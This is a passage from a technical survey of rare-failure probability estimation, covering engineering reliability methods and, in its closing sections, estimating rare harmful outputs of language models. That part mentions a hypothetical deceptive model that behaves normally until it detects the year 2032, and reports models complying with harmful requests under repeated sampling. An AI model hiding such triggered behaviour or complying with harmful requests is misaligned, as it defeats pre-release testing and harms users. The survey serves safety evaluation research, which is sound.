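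Each failure supplies a direction. The method then lowers the magnification back to 1 in steps. At each step it weights every direction by how much the probability of failure along it has changed, resamples the directions according to these weights, and moves them with short Markov chains inside the failure region. With more inputs, a small change in magnification has a larger effect on those probabilities, so the method needs more steps.

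The table shows the results of 300 runs, with Markov chains of five steps in the directional method:

| Inputs | Method | Mean estimate | Coefficient of variation | Evaluations of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Sequential directional importance sampling | 6.18 × 10⁻⁵ | 33% | 2,816 |
| 10 | Subset simulation | 6.41 × 10⁻⁵ | 32% | 4,827 |
| 10 | Sequential importance sampling | 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 52% | 5,010 |
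| 1,000 | Sequential directional importance sampling | 6.61 × 10⁻⁵ | 47% | 7,536 |
| 1,000 | Subset simulation | 6.34 × 10⁻⁵ | 35% | 4,935 |
| 1,000 | Sequential importance sampling | 6.51 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 5,020 |

With 100 inputs, the mean estimates of all three methods were within 4% of the true value. The directional method also calculates a coefficient of variation from each run. This averaged 23% with 10 inputs and 38% with 1,000, and it understated the real variation in both cases. Cheng and colleagues recommend subset simulation for problems with more than 100 inputs.

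Subset simulation copes with many inputs because of how its Markov chains move. In this version, each step takes the current point u to

√(1 − β²) u + βξ

where ξ is a fresh standard normal sample and β sets the step size. The squared length of the new point is about (1 − β²)n + β²n = n, so the chain stays in the shell. It accepts the new point whenever g is low enough. A step that simply added βξ to u would increase the squared length by β²n. With β = 0.5 and 1,000 inputs, that lowers the density by a factor of about exp(125), and the chain would practically never move.

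The accurate averages don't show that the runs kept both regions. The two half-spaces are mirror images, so a run that lost one of them would still estimate the right total, as with Breitung's four equal regions. Testing whether these methods keep several regions in high dimensions would require regions that shrink at different rates.

The test is also unusually simple because failure depends only on the sum of the inputs. Magnification may be less informative when failure depends on all the inputs in a more complicated way. In the curved example, tripling every input moves the boundary from about u₁ = 4 to about u₁ = −4. Around 91% of the magnified draws then fail, including many with a negative u₁, so their directions indicate little about where the real failures are.

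### Learning a proposal from failures

The cross-entropy method learns the centre and covariance of its proposal from a limited number of draws. With many inputs, small errors in each input add up. Suppose an engineer averages 100 independent failures to find the centre of a region in 1,000 dimensions. The average is off by about 0.1 in each input, or a total distance of about 3.2. An error of distance δ in irrelevant directions multiplies the proposal's mean square by exp(δ²), which is about 22,000 here. With 1,000 failures, the total error is about 1 and the factor is about 2.7.

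An engineer who learns each region's centre this way needs roughly as many failures from that region as there are inputs. A region with 1% of the failure probability would supply 1,000 failures only in a sample of about 100,000 failures. Beh and colleagues prove a related result for a single half-space. As failures become rarer, the proposal's divergence from the ideal density grows without limit unless the error in the proposal's direction shrinks to zero.

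The covariance is harder still to estimate, because it has 5,050 separate entries for 100 inputs. Beh, Morio and Simatos (2025), in *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling*, prove that its accuracy depends on

(number of inputs / number of draws) × largest weight

where each weight is divided by P. If this quantity approaches zero as the number of inputs grows, so does the relative error of the estimated covariance. If it grows without limit, so does the error. The largest weight tends to increase with the number of draws, so the number of draws has to grow faster than the number of inputs.

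How fast the sample must grow with the number of inputs, n, depends on λ, the proposal's smallest variance in any direction. Growth faster than n^(1/λ) is always enough, and some cases need nearly that much. For 100 inputs, n^(1/λ) is 10,000 when λ = 0.5 and 100 million when λ = 0.25, though these figures indicate a rate of growth and are not exact requirements. The best Gaussian for a half-space at distance 4 has a variance of only 0.047 in the direction of the failures, so each round that brings the proposal closer to it makes the next covariance harder to estimate.

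The theorem assumes that failure depends on a limited number of directions and that P does not approach zero, so it doesn't strictly cover rare failures. Beh, Morio and Simatos therefore also ran experiments, repeating each one 200 times. One problem had 100 inputs and a failure probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and two had 334 inputs and probabilities of 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. They used 5,000 or 10,000 draws to learn each new proposal and 2,000 for the final estimate.

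With a full covariance matrix, the standard cross-entropy method either failed to converge or gave relative errors close to 100%. Changing the variance only in the direction of the estimated centre gave satisfactory results on two of the three problems and improved the results on the third, which has a curved boundary. This approach suits a single failure region. With two mirror-image regions, the sampled failures average to roughly the origin, so the direction of the estimated centre is just sampling noise.

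In *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, Helal and Elvira (2025) present subset adaptive importance sampling, which uses a series of thresholds and several Gaussian proposals with full covariance matrices. To stabilise the covariance when it refits a proposal, the method blends the new estimate with the previous one and adds a small multiple of the identity matrix. It doesn't require failure to depend on only a few directions.

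They tested it on a half-space with a true probability of 2.33 × 10⁻⁴, against a rival that combines subset simulation with a single Gaussian of fixed covariance. Coefficients of variation are in brackets:

| Inputs | Subset adaptive importance sampling | Single Gaussian, fixed covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ (1%) | 5.72 × 10⁻⁴ (14%) |
| 40 | 2.28 × 10⁻⁴ (3%) | 1.10 × 10⁻⁴ (24%) |
| 60 | 2.31 × 10⁻⁴ (4%) | 2.70 × 10⁻⁶ (31%) |
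| 80 | 2.52 × 10⁻⁴ (5%) | 5.56 × 10⁻¹² (50%) |

With 80 inputs, the rival method's estimate was about 40 million times too low, although its coefficient of variation was only 50%. The new method made 3,000 draws from each of five proposals per round and took seven to nine rounds, for a total of 105,000 to 135,000 evaluations. Plain Monte Carlo with 120,000 draws would have an error of about 19% and roughly 14 times the new method's variance.

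This high-dimensional problem has only one failure region, and Helal and Elvira's tests with several regions all have two inputs. On the easiest version of the three-region problem that Gao and Karniadakis used, the typical relative error was 21% with two proposals and 3% with six, using 200 draws per proposal in each round. The tests therefore show that the method can handle many dimensions or several failure regions, but none of them combines the two.

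Other recent work gains accuracy by assuming that there is only one important region. Wang, Katsevich and Tong (2026), in *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events*, build a proposal from the curvature of the boundary at the design point. They prove that, with high probability, the estimate's squared relative error is below a constant divided by the number of draws. The proof requires a unique nearest failure point and a smooth boundary around it, and it limits how fast the number of inputs can grow as failures become rarer. If there is a second region, the estimate can be wrong in the same way as in the two-sided Gaussian tail.

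The 100-input spring system is a harder test because it has two unequal failure regions. Niching importance sampling did far better on it than the improved cross-entropy method. However, Kinnear and DiazDelaO made the system from a problem with fewer inputs, so failure probably still depends on only a few combinations of the 100.

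## Surrogate models: a four-branch test problem and a driving algorithm

Most of the methods so far evaluate the limit state function g thousands of times. If one evaluation takes several hours, an engineer may have time for only a hundred. The engineer then usually fits a surrogate, a fast approximation of g, to those hundred runs. Evaluating the surrogate a million times and counting the predicted failures leaves little sampling error. But the surrogate may predict safety throughout a failure region that none of the hundred runs reached.

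### Gaussian process surrogates

A Gaussian process treats g as a random smooth function, whose values are closely correlated at neighbouring inputs and almost uncorrelated at distant ones. A common choice for the correlation between two inputs a distance d apart is

r = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²))

where ℓ is the correlation length. The software usually estimates ℓ from the runs, along with the average m of g and its typical deviation s from that average.

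Suppose a single run has returned the value y. At a distance d from it, the model predicts a Gaussian distribution for g with

mean = m + r(y − m), standard deviation = s√(1 − r²)

At the run, r is 1, so the prediction is exactly y. Far from the run, r is close to 0, and the prediction returns to m with standard deviation s. For several runs, the formulas become m + kᵀK⁻¹(y − m) and s√(1 − kᵀK⁻¹k), where y lists the results, k the correlations between the new input and each run, and K the correlations among the runs. If m, s and ℓ stay fixed, another run can only reduce the standard deviation.

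For the electronic component that overheats at x = 4, g = 4 − x. Suppose the fit gives m = 4, s = 4 and ℓ = 5, and a run at x = −2.6 returned g = 6.6. At x = −3.7 the correlation with that run is 0.976, so the prediction from that run alone is a safety margin of 6.5 with a standard deviation of 0.9.

### AK-MCS

Benjamin Echard, Nicolas Gayton and Maurice Lemaire introduced AK-MCS in 2011. The name combines active learning, Kriging (another word for Gaussian process regression) and Monte Carlo simulation. The method works as follows:

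1. Draw a large pool of candidate inputs from the original density f, without simulating them.
2. Simulate a small number of them, typically about a dozen.
3. Fit a Gaussian process and calculate U = |predicted mean| / predicted standard deviation for every candidate.
4. If the smallest U is below 2, simulate that candidate and return to step 3.
5. Otherwise stop. The estimate of the failure probability is the fraction of the pool with a negative predicted mean.

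Under the fitted model, the probability that a prediction has the wrong sign is Φ(−U). A candidate with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.2 has U = 0.5 and a 31% chance of a wrong sign. A candidate with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 has U = 3 and a 0.13% chance. The method would simulate the first, since simulating the second is very unlikely to change the count. If the model is right, no candidate has more than a 2.3% chance of a wrong sign when the method stops.

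### The four-branch system

A standard test for such methods has two standard normal inputs and four ways to fail:

g = min{ 3 + 0.1(u₁ − u₂)² − (u₁ + u₂)/√2, 3 + 0.1(u₁ − u₂)² + (u₁ + u₂)/√2, u₁ − u₂ + 7/√2, u₂ − u₁ + 7/√2 }

The first two expressions give curved failure boundaries at the upper right and lower left, with design points at distance 3 from the origin. The last two give straight boundaries at the lower right and upper left, at distance 3.5. The four regions touch only at corners about 6.5 from the origin, where there is practically no probability.

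The failure probability is 2.222 × 10⁻³. Numerical integration gives 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ (40% of the total) for each curved region and 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ (10%) for each straight one. Missing one region would therefore lower the estimate by 40% or 10%.

*Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* collects 21 published results on this problem, including these:

| Method | Year | Evaluations of g | Estimate |
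|---|---|---|---|
| AK-MCS with the score U | 2011 | 96 | 2.233 × 10⁻³ |
| AK-MCS with another score, the expected feasibility function | 2011 | 101 | 2.232 × 10⁻³ |
| Cross-entropy method with a Gaussian mixture | 2013 | 3,943 | 2.15 × 10⁻³ |
| Gaussian process with subset simulation (AK-SS) | 2016 | 45 | 2.233 × 10⁻³ |
| Support vector machine with Monte Carlo | 2017 | 89 | 2.13 × 10⁻³ |

AK-MCS came within 0.5% of the correct value using 96 simulations. Plain Monte Carlo with a million simulations would have a standard error of 2.1%. All 21 estimates are within about 4% of the correct value, so none can have missed a whole failure region.

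These results are weak evidence of how often surrogates miss regions on other problems. Failure regions surround the origin on four sides, g falls smoothly toward each of them, and the failure probability is high. The developers also knew the answer. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* reports that some researchers made an exception for this example and skipped a screening step, or set the regions of interest "intuitively" by hand. In the same paper, Aleksei Gerasimov and Miroslav Vořechovský found that Gaussian process methods depend too heavily on the user's choice of correlation function.

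Maliki Moustapha, Stefano Marelli and Bruno Sudret ran a broader comparison in 2022, testing 39 combinations of surrogate, sampling method, score and stopping rule on 20 problems in more than 12,000 runs. They emphasised the benefit of pairing a surrogate with an advanced sampling method such as subset simulation. Evaluating a surrogate takes little computation, so subset simulation can use far more samples. On Breitung's piecewise linear function, runs with 500 samples usually lose the main failure region at the second threshold, whereas a population of 100,000 would have about 100 seeds there. The larger population helps only if the surrogate includes that region.

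### A failure region without candidates

AK-MCS simulates only inputs from its pool, so it can't find a region that the pool misses. This is a minor problem when the pool is large enough for an accurate estimate. An error of 5% requires about 400 failures in the pool. A region with 1% of the failure probability then contains four of them on average, and the pool misses it about 2% of the time.

For very rare failures, however, a pool that large becomes impractical even with a surrogate. Vořechovský's single-author article, which collects the four-branch results, includes a "black swan" function that fails only if u₁ exceeds 2 and u₂ exceeds 5. The failure probability is 6.5 × 10⁻⁹, so only about one in 150 pools of a million candidates would contain a failure.

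Some variants of AK-MCS therefore draw the pool by importance sampling or subset simulation, which can miss failure regions, as in the earlier sections. If the engineer who knows only about overheating drew a million candidates from the Gaussian centred at the hot limit, the estimate would leave out the cold region even if the surrogate were perfect.

### A confident prediction in the wrong place

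Suppose the engineer draws the pool from f, and the component again fails abruptly when its lubricant freezes at −3.6. Above that temperature, g shows no sign of this failure. A pool of a million points contains about 160 cold failures, so there are plenty of candidates in the missing region.

The surrogate's smoothness, however, was fitted to runs at temperatures above −3.6. At x = −3.7 the surrogate predicts a margin of 6.5 with a standard deviation of 0.9, so U is about 7.5, far above the stopping value of 2. Under the surrogate, the probability of failure there is 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. AK-MCS places its runs near the hot limit and stops with an estimate that leaves out the cold failures and is again 83% too low. A dozen starting runs drawn at random from the pool would include a cold failure about once in 500 attempts.

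A larger pool would only add more cold failures that the surrogate classifies as safe. The threshold for U doesn't prevent these errors either, because it limits the chance of error for each candidate separately, and here one wrong assumption about g produces all 160 errors.

How far the method explores depends on the fitted values of m and s. U approaches |m|/s far from every run. With m = 4 and s = 4, this ratio is 1, so the method would still simulate a sufficiently remote candidate. If the early runs varied less and the fit gave s = 1.5, the ratio would be 2.7, and the method could stop without simulating any remote candidate.

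A jump in g can also make a surrogate greatly overestimate the failure probability. Vořechovský simulated a shallow truss, two timber bars that meet at a raised joint, under a random load and with a random initial bend in one bar. The truss fails if the joint snaps through to below its supports. The simulator returned a final joint height near +1 metre for safe inputs and near −1 metre for failures, with nothing in between. A radial basis function model, which also draws a smooth surface through the simulated values, oscillated so strongly around the jump that it gave a failure probability of about 0.8, when the correct value is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵.

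### Exploring without the values of g

Vořechovský avoids both problems with jumps by ignoring the size of g and recording only whether each run failed. His method assigns every input the outcome of the nearest simulated point. It chooses each new run from two kinds of candidates:

- Exploration candidates lie on spheres around the origin in standard normal space. The first sphere leaves a probability of 0.1 outside it, the second 0.01, and so on.
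- Boundary candidates lie where the two nearest simulated points have different outcomes, so the failure boundary probably passes close by.

The method ranks both kinds by the same score:

ψ = √(f(c) f(s)) × dⁿ

Here c is the candidate, s the nearest simulated point, d the distance between them and n the number of inputs. The first factor is an average probability density and the second is proportional to a volume, so ψ approximates the amount of probability that the run would classify. Vořechovský uses the geometric mean of the densities because the arithmetic mean would favour infinitely distant candidates. The density at such a candidate is almost zero, but the arithmetic mean would still be about half the density at s, and it would be multiplied by an enormous volume.

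Unlike U, this score stays high in a large unexplored area even when every run so far has been safe. On the truss, the method found its first failure at run 30 and gave an accurate estimate after about 100 runs. A search for the design point used 122 runs and led to an estimate of 5.9 × 10⁻⁶, less than a quarter of the true value. On a function with seven failure regions at equal distances from the origin, the method found all seven after about 70 runs. Subset simulation gave incorrect estimates there with fewer than roughly 1,000 runs.

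For n inputs, the number of exploration candidates on a sphere with probability p outside it is −n ln(p/n), rounded down. With two inputs, this gives 5, 10, 15 and 19 candidates on circles of radius 2.1, 3.0, 3.7 and 4.3. Neighbouring candidates on the fourth circle are about 1.4 apart, so a narrower failure region can lie between them and be missed.

Vořechovský demonstrates this weakness on a function with twenty small, closed failure regions and one that extends to infinity. The run he presents found only nine of the twenty and estimated the failure probability at 0.0336 instead of 0.0730, which is 54% too low. By comparison, plain Monte Carlo with only 100 draws would have a relative standard error of 36%. If a small region lies among safe runs, the nearest-neighbour rule labels it safe and nothing steers new runs towards it. Vořechovský suggests stopping when ψ falls below about a hundredth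 of the estimated failure probability, but warns that this doesn't guarantee that all important regions have been found.

### Keeping account of unexplored probability

Gerasimov and Vořechovský's later method measures how much probability lies outside the region enclosed by the simulated points. With two inputs, it joins these points into triangles. A triangle counts as safe if all its corners are safe, failed if all its corners are failures, and mixed otherwise. The probability outside the triangles counts as unexplored.

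At each step, the method compares the probability of the most probable mixed triangle with Φ(−b), where b is the distance from the origin to the nearest outer edge of the network. If the triangle's probability is larger, the next run divides the triangle; otherwise, the next run goes beyond that edge. With more than two inputs, higher-dimensional equivalents replace the triangles, but the geometry requires too much computation above about eight inputs.

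On the four-branch system, the method found its first failure on the fifth run. After 60 runs, the unexplored probability was smaller than the probability in the failed triangles. After 200 runs, the estimate was 2.03 × 10⁻³, about 9% too low, and results varied very little across 500 repetitions. When Gerasimov and Vořechovský fitted a radial basis function to the values of g at the same points, 35 runs were enough for an excellent approximation of the failure boundary. Points chosen without using the values of g can therefore give an accurate smooth surrogate when g is smooth.

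The failure probability missed by the method can exceed the unexplored probability, because a triangle with three safe corners can still contain failures. Gerasimov and Vořechovský assume that every failure region extends outward to infinity, and acknowledge that a small closed region can lie inside triangles classified as safe.

### Estimating an upper bound instead

In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) use a stronger assumption to make such an account rigorous. Their method, Deep-PrAE, looks for a set that contains every failure and estimates the probability of that set, which is an upper bound on the failure probability. An inaccurate surrogate therefore makes the bound too high instead of causing the method to miss a failure region.

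Arief and colleagues assume that any input at least as extreme as a failing one also fails, a property they call orthogonal monotonicity. Suppose all the failures have positive inputs. If x fails and every coordinate of x′ is at least as large as that of x, then x′ fails too. So if x′ is safe, everything in the rectangular box between the origin and x′ is also safe. The failure region must therefore lie outside the boxes of all the safe inputs.

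For example, suppose a system with two standard normal inputs fails when both are positive and their sum exceeds 6. The failure probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A safe run at (2.9, 2.9) rules out failure in the square between the origin and that point. The rest of the positive quadrant has probability 1.9 × 10⁻³, which is a very loose upper bound. Four more safe runs, at (3.9, 1.9), (1.9, 3.9), (4.9, 0.9) and (0.9, 4.9), reduce it to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. Failed runs give a lower bound by the same reasoning. If (3.1, 3.1) fails, so does every point above and to the right of it, a region with probability 9 × 10⁻⁷.

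The boxes produce a jagged boundary with many corners, and each corner may need its own part of the importance sampling mixture. Deep-PrAE therefore replaces the boundary with a smoother one:

1. Simulate a first batch of inputs, using any rare-event method to produce some failures.
2. Train a neural network to separate the safe runs from the failures.
3. Lower the network's threshold for predicting failure until every input it classifies as safe lies inside one of the boxes.
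4. Find the dominating points of the set it classifies as failures, and estimate that set's probability by importance sampling.

The last step uses the network to check each draw, so it needs no further simulations. Arief and colleagues prove that, if the assumption holds, the result is unlikely to fall noticeably below the true failure probability, even if the number of draws grows only slowly as failures become rarer.

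The first test of Deep-PrAE was on a problem with two dominating points and failure probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with one Gaussian gave estimates about 50% too low, although its reported relative error was below 5% in most cases. Adaptive multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. Deep-PrAE's bounds contained the true value in every case, even though its first batch came from the same one-Gaussian cross-entropy runs. The boxes alone also gave valid bounds, but the upper bound was up to a hundred times looser.

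In the extended version, Arief and colleagues applied Deep-PrAE to a random walk with ten Gaussian steps. This system satisfies the assumption exactly, because making any step larger never lowers the walk's highest point. The upper bounds were at most 2.5 times the true probability.

### The driving test

The main application was a simulated car that follows another one driven by a human. The following car uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets its acceleration from its own speed, the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds. In each 60-second simulation, the lead driver's throttle changes by a random Gaussian amount every four seconds, which gives 15 inputs. A crash occurs if the gap falls below zero. In a typical crash, the lead car slows down faster than the following car can.

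Arief and colleagues varied the strength of those brakes. With the weakest brakes, which made crashes most likely, the following car could decelerate by at most 2 metres per second squared. With 10,000 samples per method, plain Monte Carlo produced no crashes in any setting. For the weakest brakes, the boxes alone had 5,644 dominating points, while the neural network's boundary had 42 and took a quarter of the time to search. Across the settings, Deep-PrAE's relative error was about a third of that from the boxes alone.

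To check whether the crash probability was below 10⁻⁸, Deep-PrAE needed 1,000 simulations and about 400 seconds in total, for a relative error of about 1%. Arief and colleagues put the time for plain Monte Carlo at 3.7 months. The 1% is the error in estimating the probability of the network's set. It does not measure how much larger that set is than the real crash region, which could not be checked because there was no reference value for the crash probability.

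The missing reference value also makes the other methods harder to judge. The one-Gaussian cross-entropy method and adaptive multilevel splitting gave stable estimates, but a mixture of 64 Gaussians and a version of Deep-PrAE that used the real crash region in its last step both gave higher ones. Arief and colleagues conclude that the two lower estimates were too low, and note that the two higher ones might also be too low, because neither comes with a guarantee.

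### When a more extreme input is safe

For the driving test, monotonicity means that if a sequence of throttle changes causes a crash, a sequence with harsher braking must cause one too. Arief and colleagues describe the driving problem as close to monotone. To check this, they plotted crashes against pairs of inputs while holding the others constant, and the crash regions looked monotone. The plots covered only the first five inputs, so they showed at most 10 of the 105 possible pairs.

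There could well be exceptions. If the lead car brakes harder early on, the following car also slows down, and its lower speed may prevent a crash when the lead car brakes sharply half a minute later. Such an exception would involve an early input and a late one, and pairs like that were not included in the plots.

If the assumption is false, the upper bound can be too low without any sign of it. Suppose the system with two inputs also fails when both are between 1.8 and 2.2, perhaps because of a resonance. This adds 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ to the failure probability. None of the five safe runs falls in that square, but the box of the run at (2.9, 2.9) covers it, so the method treats it as safe. The supposed upper bound stays at 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, about a quarter of the true value.

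A failure inside the box of a safe run would disprove the assumption, but such a contradiction is unlikely to turn up by chance when the inputs have many coordinates. It requires one input to be larger than the other in every coordinate, which happens in only about 1 in 16,000 pairs of independent random inputs with 15 coordinates.

Arief and colleagues acknowledge that Deep-PrAE has no guarantee for systems that aren't monotone. They suggest training a transformation of the inputs that would make the failure region monotone, but leave this to future work. An engineer using such a transformation would have to show that the transformed region is monotone, including where no simulation has yet failed.

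## Language models whose failures are too rare to sample

A language model can pass every test before release and still fail regularly in use, because it answers far more prompts than anyone can test. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure with a probability of one in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day. By the rule of three, 3,000 safe test answers rule out only failure probabilities above one in 1,000, which corresponds to 2.5 million failures a day. Even this bound holds only if the test prompts resemble the real ones.

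Text is also harder to work with than the inputs of an engineering model. It has no standard normal space, so a prompt has no distance from the origin and there is no design point to search for. Nobody knows the density f of real prompts either. It depends on what users will ask, which changes over time, and some users are trying to make the model fail.

Researchers therefore simplify the problem. Some choose an artificial distribution of prompts, while others fix the prompt and estimate how often the model fails on it. The same prompt may get thousands of safe answers and then a harmful one, because models usually pick each word at random from a list of weighted options.

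### Rare outputs of small models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set up a test problem with known answers. The task was to estimate the probability that a random prompt makes a model output a given token (a word or piece of a word). The models were small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton drew the tokens in each prompt independently from one of eight distributions. The model gave every possible next token a score, called a logit, and always output the token with the highest score.

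The reference values came from running the models on 2³² prompts per distribution, about 4.3 billion. Target tokens were then chosen with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain Monte Carlo would usually not produce the target even once.

Two of their methods are importance samplers:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling keeps the tokens of a prompt independent of each other, but makes some of them more common at each position. It uses the gradient of the target's logit to decide which ones.
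- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling runs a Markov chain through whole prompts and favours those with a high target logit, so it can also learn which tokens work in combination.

Either method can miss a family of failing prompts. Suppose the model outputs the target if the prompt contains tokens A and B, or if it contains C and D, and the two pairs are equally common. If the first method learns A and B, its proposal will rarely produce C and D together, and a typical estimate will be half the true value. The gradient may not help, because adding C to a prompt without D might not raise the logit. A Markov chain that changes one token at a time has to pass through prompts with only one token of each pair, which it will rarely accept if their logits are low.

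### Extrapolating from activations

The other two methods run the model on ordinary prompts, record its activations (the numbers it computes internally), and extrapolate from them, without searching for a failing prompt. Gaussian Logit Difference records how far the target's logit lies below the highest logit, fits a Gaussian to these gaps, and calculates the probability that the gap closes. Quadratic Logit Decomposition takes the vector from which the model computes its logits and splits it into a part that favours the target and a remainder. It then combines each target-favouring part with every remainder, as if the two were independent. 65,536 prompts therefore yield 4.3 billion artificial vectors, equal to the number of prompts in the reference run.

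The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton work, proposed estimating the probability of failures that no search will find. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* presents ways to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without testing the model on concrete inputs. In the talk *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), Jacob Hilton gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Wu and Hilton give a more clear-cut example, a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number that looks random. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is computationally infeasible, but treating the outputs as random gives an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for that hash.

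The hash example works because we know how the model computes its output. The two tested methods use much less information and can miss a separate mechanism, just as a search can. Suppose the target's logit is on average 10 below the highest, with a standard deviation of 2. The Gaussian fit gives a probability of Φ(−5), or 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. If one prompt in 100,000 also triggers a separate mechanism that always produces the target, the true probability is about 36 times higher. Nearly half of all runs with 65,536 prompts would include such a prompt, but a single one would barely change the fitted mean and standard deviation.

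Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

r − ln(r) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Importance sampling beat activation extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. In a reply to the forum question *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, a commenter called this a negative result for the Center's agenda, but not a conclusive one, because these were only the first experiments.

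### How the scoring affects the ranking

An estimate of zero has an infinite Itakura–Saito loss. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero, so the unadjusted estimates can be compared. For the rarest tokens, the importance samplers often returned zero because they found no prompt that produced the target. Quadratic Logit Decomposition never returned zero, but it overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

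They also introduce a method that applies adaptive multilevel splitting to the activations, using the gap between the target's logit and its closest rival's as the level function. The Markov chain that moves the copied activation vectors follows a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to activations from ordinary prompts.

When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat the three earlier methods tested on the one-layer and four-layer models, and nearly tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate. Preferring overestimates may be reasonable in a safety assessment, but this upward bias comes from a false independence assumption and isn't guaranteed to compensate for a missed mechanism.

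Splitting has a similar weakness, since its fitted distribution describes ordinary activations. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a mismatch between the tails of the fitted and real distributions. They also say the sampler may reach activations that no actual prompt can produce. The reference values are uncertain too, because at a probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion prompts contain only about four hits, which gives a relative standard error of 48%.

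In 2026, Wilson Wu, Hilton and others published a more ambitious version of the Center's idea that uses no sampling. It tracks how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, and it can outperform Monte Carlo, including on rare events. So far it applies only to wide networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. These networks have no learned mechanisms that the method could miss.

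### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure how close each test prompt comes to causing a failure, then extrapolate to a larger number of prompts. They measure this by the elicitation probability, the chance p that a random answer to the prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. Even when a test with one answer per prompt records no failures, the elicitation probabilities can show that some prompts are far riskier than others.

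The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate p for each of m test prompts.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The score there gives the highest elicitation probability to expect among n prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest of many independent values approaches one of three forms. For the Gumbel form, the logarithm of the share of values above a threshold falls linearly in the tail. Jones and colleagues argue that their scores should behave this way, by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models, and in their experiments the highest scores often did.

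They tested forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts against outcomes for 10,000 or more, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test prompts instead of only the riskiest. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude:

| Forecast quantity | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
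| Share of prompts above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The first forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the highest elicitation probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

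Most of these tests counted only one exact harmful sentence as a failure, not paraphrases of it, because a single pass through the model gives the probability of an exact sentence. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term, and its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

### A second family of prompts

The forecast assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones, and that the tail follows the same trend beyond the riskiest test prompt. A rare second family of prompts can make the second assumption false even when the first is true.

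Suppose that for nearly all prompts the highest elicitation probability among n prompts follows the line exactly, with −ln p = 30/n^0.1. One prompt in 100,000 belongs to a different family, perhaps an unusual combination of language and format, and has an elicitation probability of 0.5. An evaluation with 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of these. The ten highest scores then lie close to the line, and the forecast looks like this:

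| Number of prompts | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability | Chance that a prompt from the second family occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1% |
| 10,000 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10% |
| 100,000 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.995% |

For a million prompts with one answer each, the forecast from the line is 0.006 expected failures. The true expected number is about 5, so the forecast is almost 1,000 times too low. Repeating the evaluation probably won't help, because there is a 90% chance that ten independent sets of 1,000 prompts will all miss the second family.

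The rare evaluation that does include such a prompt overestimates the risk instead. One extreme score among the ten changes the line's slope so much that the forecast is an elicitation probability of about 0.99 among 10,000 prompts, although 90% of batches of that size contain nothing above 10⁻³.

The published accuracy figures provide little evidence about this problem. Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts on each topic from a single instruction, so the prompts were probably much more alike than those of real users. They acknowledge that an evaluation may be too small to capture the extreme tail, and that adversaries may adapt to the model. They also suggest updating the forecast during deployment. In the example, this would reveal the second family when its first prompt arrived, on which the model has an even chance of failing.

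### Rare answers to a single prompt

The forecast needs an elicitation probability for every test prompt, and estimating a small one is itself a rare-event problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how common such small probabilities are. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When it generated 10,000 random answers per request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

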